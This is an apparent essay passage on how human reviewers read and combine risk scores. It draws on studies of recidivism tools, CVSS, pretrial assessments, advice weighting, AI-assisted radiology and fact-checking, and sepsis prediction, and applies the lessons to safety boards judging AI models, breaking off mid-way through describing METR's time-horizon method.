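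The difference between the scales was smaller and less certain in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), which tested them on predictions about released prisoners. The researchers built an algorithm from the questions in RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalonia's justice department uses. Online participants assessed 11 cases, first alone and then with the algorithm's prediction. One group of 66 saw probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, and another of 63 saw scores from 0 to 10 that placed each prisoner relative to others.

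Portela and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5. With the algorithm's help, the absolute group reached 0.67 and the relative group 0.62, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A small control group that never saw the algorithm reached 0.65. In an earlier round, people who saw only labels (0.62) did about as well as people who saw labels and numbers (0.61). The algorithm itself scored only 0.61 on those cases, so neither group had much to gain from it.

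The AUC is also a poor measure of whether people understand a scale, because it depends only on the order of their estimates. A participant who halved every estimate would get the same AUC. Reading a relative score of 6 out of 10 as a 60 per cent chance could be a serious mistake in a parole hearing, but it would not show up in the AUC.

Portela and colleagues also held focus groups with 13 of their participants. The experts on prisons and crime considered a reoffending risk above 30 per cent high, while some of the data scientists didn't consider even 50 per cent high. If someone in one group wrote "high risk" in a report for the other, the writer and reader would have different probabilities in mind. The paper is inconsistent about which scale people preferred. One passage reports a general preference for the relative scale, and another says that professionals preferred the absolute one.

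The experts also admitted that they sometimes adjust their RisCanvi answers. If a prisoner's score seems too high or too low, they offset one item with another until the total matches their own view. The score then partly repeats the professional's opinion, so a judge who treats the two as independent evidence counts the same judgement twice. Changing the scale would not reveal this double counting.

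### Understanding a score and deciding with it

A format can change what readers believe without changing what they do. Batastini and colleagues found that the format affected the former jurors' estimates of risk, but they found no differences between the groups in sentencing or release decisions. With 155 people spread over several formats, they could easily have missed a modest effect on those decisions.

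Parikh and colleagues also asked the doctors whether they would refer each patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss plans for future care. The algorithm improved the doctors' estimates, but only about 1 per cent of these recommendations changed. In the case with the worst prognosis, 94 per cent of doctors already recommended palliative care and 98 per cent already recommended discussing future care, which left almost no room for change. But in the case with the best prognosis, only 43 per cent had recommended palliative care, so a lack of room can't fully explain the result.

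Guidelines recommend both measures for all three patients, whatever their life expectancy, so a more accurate estimate gave the doctors little reason to change a correct decision. The doctors had also given an answer minutes earlier and may have wanted to stay consistent. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the new estimates didn't cross whatever threshold the doctors had in mind. Suppose a safety board refuses any model that it thinks has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm. A clearer display that corrects the board's estimate from 50 to 30 per cent wouldn't change its decision, but one that corrects it from 12 to 8 per cent would.

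Testing how well reviewers understand a display can't settle whether it improves their decisions. A display may also be useful even if decisions don't change in an experiment, because the cases tested may have been too far from the threshold for a misreading to affect the outcome. Researchers who want to know whether a display helps safety boards should include borderline models, where a misreading is most likely to change the decision.

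### Severity mistaken for risk

Readers can also understand a number and still mistake what it measures. Security teams often rank software flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends only on properties of the flaw, such as whether an attack works without any action by a user. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that this score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

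Risk also depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and on what the affected machine does. Suppose a hospital has the same flaw on two machines, its public booking server and a test computer with no network connection. The base score is identical, but only the booking server needs urgent attention. CVSS covers these factors with two further groups of inputs, called threat and environmental metrics. Each organisation must supply these itself, because public databases typically provide only base scores.

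If an organisation doesn't specify whether attackers can already exploit a flaw or how important the affected machine is, the formula assumes the most severe value for each. A team that reads base scores as risk therefore treats every flaw as though attackers could already exploit it on a machine of the highest importance. This overstates most risks and hides the differences between flaws that the team most needs to decide what to fix first.

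Readers can also mistake the scores for amounts. To build CVSS version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of inputs into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. It turned their answers into Elo ratings and fitted the resulting order onto the scale from 0 to 10, so an 8 doesn't mean twice as much damage as a 4. FIRST set the boundaries between "medium", "high" and "critical" by averaging where five committee members placed them.

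Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in 2018 that too many organisations use CVSS base scores to determine their risk, as TechTarget reports in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) note in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that some organisations convert the scores directly into decisions. The designers of CVSS version 3.0 meant its scores to be accurate to within half a point. Flaws are rated "critical" from 9.0, and Spring and colleagues calculate that a flaw scored 8.9 has about a 40 per cent chance of being critical. A company that fixes critical flaws immediately and lets high ones wait would be relying on a distinction that the scores are too imprecise to support.

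FIRST tries to prevent the substitution by asking anyone who publishes a score to call it CVSS-B if it uses only the base metrics, CVSS-BT if it adds threat and CVSS-BTE if it uses all three groups. This is a minimal way of showing a score's components, and it can correct one mistake, the belief that somebody has already considered the threat. It only works for readers who know what the letters mean. The "CBRN: A−" on the Systemic Risk Index has no such code to show that it covers only refusals.

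Spring and colleagues want to replace the number with a decision tree, in which an organisation answers a few questions about a flaw and arrives at one of four actions: defer, fix during scheduled maintenance, fix sooner than usual, or fix immediately. Because the results are actions, readers can't mistake them for measures of severity. The tree also lets a hospital and a maker of word processors reach different conclusions about the same flaw. Borderline cases remain because somebody still has to choose an answer to each question. Spring and colleagues describe the tree as a hypothesis that needs testing.

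### One score for two outcomes

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to hold a defendant until trial. Many of these scores combine the defendant's risk of missing a court date with the risk of being arrested again. Partnership on AI opposes this practice in *Requirement 3* and wants a separate score for each outcome whenever the outcomes call for different responses.

The table shows two invented defendants. The two events are assumed to be independent, so the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are their separate chances.

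| | Misses a court date | Police make another arrest | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 28% | 3% | about 30% |
| Second defendant | 5% | 26% | about 30% |

The combined score is a real probability and could be perfectly calibrated, so a judge is right to read it as a 30 per cent chance. But a judge who takes it to mean a 30 per cent chance of another crime overstates the danger from the first defendant tenfold.

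Missed hearings and new crimes also have different causes. A parent who can't find childcare is more likely to miss a hearing but not much more likely to commit a crime. Text-message reminders or a lift to court might solve the first defendant's problem but would do little about the second's. Partnership on AI also separates people who flee deliberately from people who forget, because only those who forget are likely to benefit from a reminder. It notes that many jurisdictions allow only one reason for detention before trial, so using a combined score there may be illegal.

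The objection doesn't apply to every composite. If a court had to respond to both risks in the same way and cared equally about both, the combined probability would be enough. These conditions rarely hold for AI models. A developer might respond to a biological risk by filtering dangerous material from the training data, and to a loss-of-control risk by restricting what the model can do without approval. A single score may be enough to show that a model needs attention, but the people who have to act on it need to know which risk raised the score.

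A written warning next to the score is an easier remedy. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin court required sentencing reports that include a score from the risk tool COMPAS to carry several cautions about its accuracy. Partnership on AI considers this a useful first step but expects judges to stop noticing text that appears at the start of every report. It also points out that the cautions give judges no guidance on how to interpret the score. A warning that a score may be inaccurate would not help a judge tell apart the two defendants in the table.

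### How computer scientists read leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about AI leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark results or users' votes. Five were doctoral students, one a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. According to the paper, all eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as a way to narrow the search before choosing a model by other means. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted.

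The interviews contain examples of the problems in the earlier experiments. One participant said of a widely used benchmark, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". This person could see which score was higher but couldn't tell whether four points mattered. All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on votes, partly because they found them easier to interpret. But five of them also raised the possibility that someone could manipulate the votes, so a score that seems easier to understand isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Five participants wanted separate results for different kinds of task.

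The paper's counts make its main finding less certain than it sounds. The text describes all participants as distrusting leaderboards yet still using them, but a tally of the themes lists scepticism for six people and the use of leaderboards as a filter for only three. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewer showed participants an overview of the main designs. Not all of the opinions can therefore describe a habit of using rankings despite distrusting them, and some may be first reactions to something new.

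Eight interviews can show that some people read scores in a particular way and what reasons they give for it, but not how common that reading is. Even if the eight had been a random sample and had all agreed, the true share of computer scientists who agree could be as low as 69 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. But Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through one university department and personal contacts, and don't claim that the results generalise. The interviews also record only what people say they do, as nobody observed them choosing a model.

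Researchers can reasonably use a ranking they distrust. A leaderboard like the one Hardy and colleagues reanalysed is good enough for shortlisting, even though its exact order means little. A researcher who uses it only to make a shortlist understands the score better than one who trusts it completely or refuses to look at it.

Several of the eight put more faith in trying a model themselves. This avoids obscure numbers, but they must then generalise from the few questions they try to all the others they might ask. Such inferences about people are usually right, because someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly do long division. A language model's traits don't necessarily go together in the same way, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found for refusals and truthfulness. A reviewer who sees a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent may conclude that it is responsible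 in general, but has learned almost nothing about whether its medical advice is true.

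## How people combine a score with their own judgement

Most reviewers have a view of their own before they see a score. When the score disagrees with it, they can keep their view, adopt the score or settle somewhere in between. Researchers describe where people end up with the weight on advice. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, ask for the estimate again, and calculate

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

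A person who starts at 40, sees a score of 80 and ends at 50 has moved a quarter of the way to the score, so the score's weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the score and 1 if they adopt it.

How much weight a reviewer should give the score depends on what the reviewer knows. A weight of 0.25 is far too low for a reviewer who is less accurate than the score and knows nothing that it leaves out, but probably too high for one who has just learned that the evaluators tested the wrong version of the model.

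### Averaging where one should add

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong study predictions that depend on public inputs, which the algorithm uses and the person can also see, and on private information that only the person has. Ideally, the person would start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for the private information. The researchers suspect that people instead use naive advice weighting, averaging the algorithm's prediction with their own in a fixed proportion.

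A fashion retailer's algorithm might predict sales of 100 coats from the price, the season and past sales. The retailer's buyer also knows that an actor wore the coat on television last night. This will sell another 20 coats, but the algorithm doesn't take it into account, so the right prediction is 120. However, the buyer is worse than the algorithm at predicting sales from the other three inputs. She predicts 70 from them and adds 20 for the television appearance, so her unaided estimate is 90. If she then averages her 90 with the algorithm's 100, she predicts 95.

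She had good news about the coat, but it led her to lower a forecast that was already too low. No other weighting would have given her the right answer, because any average of 90 and 100 lies between them, and the right answer was 120. In the formula for weight on advice, moving from 90 to 120 after seeing 100 is a weight of 3, which a researcher might well mistake for an error.

For the next coat, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the buyer has no information beyond what it uses. She estimates 70 from the public inputs and averages the two numbers to get 85, when she should have adopted the algorithm's prediction.

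Both failures follow from one expression. Let $w$ be her weight on the score, $e$ her error in reading the public inputs and $p$ the effect of her private information. If the algorithm reads the public inputs correctly, her final estimate differs from the right answer by

$$(1-w)\,e - w\,p$$

For the first coat, $e$ is −30 and $p$ is +20. Equal weights leave her 25 too low, 15 from the half of her error that she kept and 10 from the half of her knowledge that she discarded. Raising $w$ removes more of the error but also more of the knowledge. People who average therefore stay too close to a score when they know something valuable and move too far from it when they don't.

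### The demand experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's prediction. Their private information was valuable for every product, of little value for every product, or valuable for some products and of little value for the rest.

The mixed condition is the important one because people in it need to change how much weight they give the algorithm from product to product. In the other conditions, a fixed weight can work tolerably well. People can put nearly all the weight on the algorithm if their private information is never worth much, or most of it on their own judgement if that information is always valuable.

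An invented example shows how much it can matter to vary the algorithm's weight between products. Suppose a person's errors in reading the public inputs are typically 20 units, and their private information shifts the correct answer by about 40 units for half the products and not at all for the rest. Even if they can only average their own estimate with the algorithm's, they should give the algorithm a weight of 0.2 for the first half and 1 for the second. The best single weight for all the products is a third, which makes the typical error about 29 per cent larger than using the two separate weights.

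Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants tended towards a constant weight, though some may not have used exactly the same weight for all 20 products. This tendency increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

Safety boards probably face something like the mixed condition. A board may know little about most models beyond their test results, but have a credible report that one developer trained its model on the test questions. If the board gives the composite about half the weight in every case, it will give too little weight to that report and too much to its hunches about the other models.

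Adjusting a composite score is harder than adjusting a sales forecast. A buyer can estimate that a television appearance will sell 20 more coats and add 20 to the forecast, because the algorithm predicts coat sales. Reviewers can't tell how many points a leaked test added to a model's score on a capability index without knowing how the model would have done on questions it hadn't seen. They may do better to adjust the affected component, or to estimate the probability of a particular harm, than to adjust the composite directly.

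Changing the question can also keep people's errors about the public inputs out of the answer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that it doesn't use. The buyer would answer "20 more" instead of "90". A firm that hears only "90" can't tell whether she means 70 plus good news or 100 minus bad news. Ibrahim and colleagues prove, for simplified models of forecasting, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast when human judgement contains random error.

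### Counting the same fact twice

The buyer can only answer that question properly if she knows what the algorithm uses. Suppose she notices that the shop is discounting the coat, which will add 10 sales. The algorithm uses the price, so its prediction of 100 already includes those sales. If she doesn't know this, she adds them again and predicts 110 instead of the correct 100.

Telling her to adjust for what she knows instead of averaging would correct her first mistake but encourage this one. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore also tested feature transparency, or telling people which inputs an algorithm uses.

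A score can also account for only part of a fact's effect. If the algorithm adds 10 coats for a discount of this size, but this discount will sell 18 more because a rival has just run out of stock, the buyer should add 8. This happens often in AI evaluations. For example, a risk score may include a hacking test that the evaluators ran without the tools the customer will give the model. A reviewer who raises the score because of the test result is double counting, but one who raises it because of the tools is not, even though both would say they were worried about hacking.

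### When the person and the score share evidence

A reviewer can count the same evidence twice without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A score, read correctly, implies an 80 per cent chance that it is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. The reviewer's own reading of the evidence gives the same odds. If the two rest on separate evidence, the reviewer should multiply the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if both rest entirely on the same test results, the reviewer's reading adds nothing and the chance is still 80 per cent.

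Radiologists appear to make mistakes when they combine AI predictions with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz compared radiologists who had AI help with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs correctly (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions, and they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

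These two errors can partly cancel. In the example, a reviewer who treats the score's 4 to 1 as only 2 to 1, and ignores the overlap, reaches 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, when the right answer is 80 per cent. Persuading this reviewer to trust the score fully, without mentioning the overlap, would raise the estimate to 94 per cent, further from the right answer. So encouraging people to trust a score more could make their estimates worse, even if they currently trust it too little.

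The radiology study concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. One of the two main factors in whether the AI helps is how much its information adds to what the person already knows. By that standard, a very accurate score can be nearly useless to an expert who has read the same evidence, and a mediocre score may help the expert a great deal if it is based on different evidence.

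People reviewing an AI model often rely on some of the same evidence used to calculate its score. If a reviewer reads the developer's published test results and then looks up a composite built from the same tests, the composite is not independent evidence. Agreement between the two mainly suggests that the composite was calculated correctly.

### Overconfidence or distrust

People who give a score too little weight might distrust the score or overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these explanations in an online experiment. They paid people to classify statements as true or false, and GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

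The first stage measured how often people were right at each probability the AI gave. If the AI gives a 95 per cent chance that a statement is true, someone who always agrees will be right 95 per cent of the time. When the AI was confident, people did significantly worse than that, so they must have been overriding it too often.

A small calculation shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false before anyone sees the evidence. The AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, while the participant's own evidence favours "false" by 2 to 1. The correct combined odds are 2 to 1 for "true", or a probability of 67 per cent.

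- An overconfident participant thinks his own evidence is worth 4 to 1. The two sides cancel, and he says 50 per cent.
- A distrustful participant values her own evidence correctly but takes the AI's 4 to 1 as only 2 to 1. She also says 50 per cent.

The overconfident and distrustful participants respond differently to a statement about which neither has any evidence of their own. The overconfident participant now accepts the AI's 80 per cent, because he has no evidence of his own to overrate, while the distrustful one still lowers it to 67. Researchers can use differences like this to distinguish overconfidence from distrust, by comparing how people respond to their own evidence and to the AI's.

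Agarwal and colleagues attribute almost all of the under-response to overconfidence. Participants reacted about as strongly as they should to the AI's probabilities, but too strongly to their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the earlier radiology work, which attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI. The tasks and the people differed, so both findings could be right. The difference matters to designers because publishing a score's track record might persuade a reviewer who distrusts the score, but it would not help one who already trusts it and trusts their own judgement more.

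In the second stage, participants worked under five arrangements.

| Who classifies the statements | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | Highest of the five |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | No AI help | No detectable difference from the highest |
| People only | The AI's probability | Best without automation |
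| People only | One of three probabilities | No detectable difference from the exact probability |
| People only | No AI help | Significantly worse than with the exact probability |

The AI's help was useful when people had to make every decision. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added almost no benefit. This makes sense because a probability near 50 per cent contains little information. Dividing the work between people and the AI was still more accurate than leaving every decision to GPT-4o.

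Exact probabilities and three levels produced nearly the same results, which suggests that coarse scores may do little harm as long as readers know what each level means, though they don't improve on exact ones. Each of the three levels was a probability, whereas jurors had to interpret a bare "high risk" for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues had wondered whether vaguer information would make people work harder. They did find that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to justify withholding information.

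At least 7.7 per cent of the participants' wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly, and the true share could be much larger. But most of the mistakes may have happened because neither the AI nor the person knew enough, which no display can fix.

The case for involving people in this task also weakens as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still give people some statements to check but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Checking a statement against a database favours that result because the statement has a known answer, whereas reviewers of a new AI model often have to judge a use that nobody has tested.

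### Adjusting a score with nothing to add

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested people who, unlike the fact-checkers, had almost no evidence of their own. Green and Chen trained a risk score on the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. The score used five inputs: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and previous failures to appear in court. Each online participant then read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date. The profiles contained the same five facts, plus race and gender. One group also saw the score.

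The 554 participants made 13,850 predictions. Green and Chen rewarded each prediction with $1-(\text{prediction}-\text{outcome})^2$, so a prediction of 30 per cent for a defendant who caused no trouble earned 0.91. People maximise this reward by giving their honest estimate. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, a false positive was a prediction of trouble for a defendant who caused none.

| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
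|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People who saw the score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. Only 23.7 per cent of them beat the score over their 25 predictions, and some of those must have been lucky, given so few predictions.

The rewards also suggest that little skill was involved. In the full set of records, 29.8 per cent of defendants caused trouble. If the rate was the same in the experiment, a participant who answered "30 per cent" every time, without reading any profiles, could have expected a reward of about 0.791. That is slightly more than participants earned when they saw both the profile and the score. The score has only a small advantage over this strategy, so the experiment is better evidence of how people worsen the predictions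 of a modest score than of how they would use an excellent one.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence with a group version of the weight on advice. For each defendant, they compared the average prediction of people who saw the score with the average of people who didn't. If the unaided group averaged 60 per cent, the score was 30 and the aided group averaged 42, the influence would be 18/30, or 0.6. They left out 112 defendants for whom the unaided average was within 5 points of the score, because dividing by such a small difference gives erratic results. The average influence for the rest was 0.61.

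An average of 0.61 can combine cases in which people moved different distances towards the score. People's predictions matched the score exactly in 40.8 per cent of cases, were higher in 26.9 per cent and were lower in 32.3 per cent. The score's influence grew with the gap between it and what people thought without it, whereas strict naive advice weighting would require the influence to be constant. These participants varied how far they followed the score, but this did not make them more accurate than the score.

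People tended to adjust upward from the score for defendants who were younger, had more prior arrests and convictions, had missed court before or were accused of a violent crime. The score already included all of these facts. Green and Chen describe this as essentially double counting, and it is the most direct evidence of this error in these experiments.

However, averaging could produce the same pattern. A participant who overestimates how much prior arrests matter will make unaided estimates that are too high for people with many arrests. Averaging those estimates with the score gives a result above the score, even if the participant never consciously adds anything for the arrests. Of the 156 people who described their method, 79 started from the score and 58 started from their own judgement, so both methods were probably common. The two groups earned the same average reward, 0.79. The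 10 who simply followed the score earned 0.81 and the 9 who ignored it earned 0.77, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

This double counting affected black defendants more than white defendants. People predicted a higher risk than the score for 30 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants. Green and Chen found no direct effect of race on these adjustments after accounting for the other facts, but the black defendants had more prior arrests and convictions on average, so counting those facts twice raised their predicted risk more. More directly, when the score was higher than the unaided group's estimate, it also had more influence on predictions about black defendants (0.68) than about white defendants (0.54).

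The participants could not tell how well they were doing, either. Those who expressed more confidence performed slightly worse, and people's ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they saw. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen repeated the exercise with bail and loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than they were without the score, but no version led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate than when it wasn't.

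The participants were members of the public who lacked the private information that gives a professional a reason to depart from a score. The only facts they had that the score didn't use were race and gender, which developers of such tools commonly leave out on purpose. The experiments therefore show what people do when they have no good reason to adjust a score, but can't show how well people adjust when they have one.

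### A judge who overrode the score

Judges usually know things that the score doesn't take into account. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people after arrest on a signature alone or require cash bail. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of cases.

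The assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history to calculate separate scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, into one recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge therefore had both the separate scores and a composite.

It is hard to tell whether the score helped, because nobody can observe how someone required to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the change in errors. In a hypothetical version of the trial, 1,000 arrestees are randomly assigned to each group. Without the score, the judge releases 500 people who cause no trouble and 200 who do. With it, the judge releases 500 who cause no trouble and 180 who do. Because assignment was random,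 both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. The judge released 500 of them in each group, so the number who needlessly faced bail must also be about the same. The score therefore prevented about 20 errors, even though the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

In the real trial, the score increased the judge's agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but left the rate of wrong decisions unchanged. The judge still went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. If a score changes decisions without changing accuracy, its good and bad influences must roughly cancel out. However, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

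Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated that following the recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. Letting a large language model decide would also have been worse. Taken together, the judge's overrides improved on the score, whereas Green and Chen's participants did worse than if they had followed it.

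Private information could explain this result, since the assessment uses nine facts and a judge at a hearing has access to much more. But the judge was also more lenient than the recommendation in most of their disagreements, and leniency alone could produce the same result. If 100 people each have a 30 per cent chance of causing trouble and a formula recommends bail for all of them, following it leads to 70 unnecessary bail decisions. A judge who knows nothing about any of them and releases them all makes only 30 mistakes.

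Whether that judge has done better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one harmful release is as bad as three unnecessary bail decisions, the 30 mistakes count as 90 and following the formula is better. For this reason, the framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues lets researchers weight the two kinds of error differently. An override can reflect a disagreement about values, which testing the score's accuracy won't resolve. A safety board that rejects a model with a passing score may simply be more cautious than whoever set the pass mark.

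Field evidence from child protection is mixed. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a risk score that omits the facts of the current allegation, so the workers who used it always had important information that the score lacked. Access to the score changed their decisions only modestly, and the effect faded with time. They also cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in a similar setting, in which a risk model made interventions more accurate and hospital-reported injuries fell.

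### When an override is worth making

The fact-checking experiment offers the cleanest comparison because it used the same people and the same AI throughout. People reduced accuracy by overriding the AI when it was confident, and improved it somewhat when the AI was uncertain. The judge is harder to compare with Green and Chen's participants because they differ in too many ways. The judge was a professional and had more information than the participants did, and the cut-off for the recommendation may not have suited the way the researchers counted errors.

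Having private information isn't enough to justify an override, because people also have to estimate its effect. Let $\sigma_p$ be the typical size of that effect and $\sigma_n$ the typical error in a person's estimate of it. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects and neither has a consistent direction, the person should make only a fraction of the adjustment that seems right:

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

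If private facts that the score omits typically justify changing it by 10 points, and people misjudge that change by 15, they should make about 0.31 of the adjustment they think is right. Making the full adjustment would be less accurate than leaving the score alone, even though the facts are real. If the facts typically justify a 20-point change and people misjudge it by 5, the fraction is 0.94, so they should adjust almost fully.

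Demand planners can learn these quantities from experience, since they find out each season how many coats they sold. Judges learn less, because they never see what the people they detained would have done. Reviewers of AI models may learn almost nothing, because serious harms are rare and a model that a board rejects can't cause any. Reviewers could record each adjustment and the reason for it, but it might be many years before they could tell whether the adjustments were any good.

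A reviewer who knows that a model will have unsupervised access to a hospital network can be sure that the risk is higher than the score indicates, but has little basis for saying by how much. Instead of adjusting the score, the reviewer may do better to ask for a test under those conditions or approve the model without the network access.

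## Scores used outside the conditions they were calibrated for

A score can be accurate for the cases its builders checked but wrong for the case a reviewer has to judge. This happens when the outcome is rarer or more common than it was among the original cases, when the same test results imply something different about the outcome, or when a case lies beyond the range the tests can measure. A short calculation can correct for the first problem, but the other two usually call for new tests.

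### When harm is rarer or more common

Suppose evaluators calibrated a risk score on a group of AI models, 10 per cent of which later caused a serious incident. One pattern of test results appeared in 27 per cent of the harmful models and 7 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 27 harmful and 63 harmless ones would have this pattern, so the score for it is 27 out of 90, or 30 per cent.

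A regulator then uses the score in a market where only 2 per cent of models cause serious incidents. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are harmful. The pattern appears in 54 of these and in 686 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The risk for a model with this pattern is now 54 out of 740, or about 7 per cent, but its score is still 30.

The regulator can make this correction without knowing how often the pattern appears in each group. The rule is

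$$\text{odds of harm} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds at the base rate}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. A risk of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, and a base rate of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the odds are 1 to 49, and multiplying them by 3.9 gives odds of about 0.08, or a risk of about 7 per cent.

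| Base rate where the reviewer uses the score | What a score of 30% really means |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 10% (as in the calibration) | 30% |
| 30% | 62% |

Evaluators often cause this problem by filling their test sets with harmful examples so that they have enough to study. Suppose a company tests a program that flags malicious requests to a chatbot, and half of the test requests are malicious. The program flags 90 per cent of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one real request in 10,000 is malicious, fewer than 1 per cent of its flags will be correct, even though it still flags the same percentage of malicious and harmless requests.

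The correction assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, but whether it does depends on why harm became rarer. If developers have fixed the problems that were easiest to detect, the remaining harmful models will look more like harmless ones, so the ratio will be below 3.9 and the true risk below 7 per cent. A reviewer also needs an estimate of the new base rate, which for serious harm from AI may be little more than a guess. A guess can still be useful, because the table shows how much the estimated risk depends on the base rate.

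### When the same evidence means something else

The relation between the components and the outcome can also change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this concept shift and gives changing diagnostic criteria for mental illness as one example. Two patients with identical symptoms could then get different diagnoses in different years. In AI testing, the questions of a coding benchmark might leak into developers' training data. A score of 70 per cent would then be weaker evidence that a model can write software, and adjusting for the base rate wouldn't fix that.

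A score used in hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in use than its developer reported. The developer, Epic, is a large American supplier of medical records software, and its model calculates the score from data in a patient's record. Epic reported an AUC, an accuracy measure on which guessing gets 0.5, of between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

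Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. If set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds.

A different base rate can't explain the drop in AUC. The AUC measures how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the hospital treats. The score must have separated the two groups less well in Michigan than in Epic's figures. The patients or their treatment may have differed, Epic may have counted different cases as sepsis, or its own test may have been too easy. The validation shows that the published accuracy didn't carry over to this hospital, but it doesn't show why.

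The base rate still affects how likely sepsis is after an alert. The model flagged 33 per cent of the stays with sepsis and 17 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. An alert therefore raised the estimated probability of sepsis from 7 per cent to 12 per cent. On a ward where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the same alert would raise it to only about 4 per cent.

### When a model outgrows its tests

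AI models improve so fast that they often reach the top of the range a test can measure. The best-known example is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

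METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. The AI model then gets six attempts at every task. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

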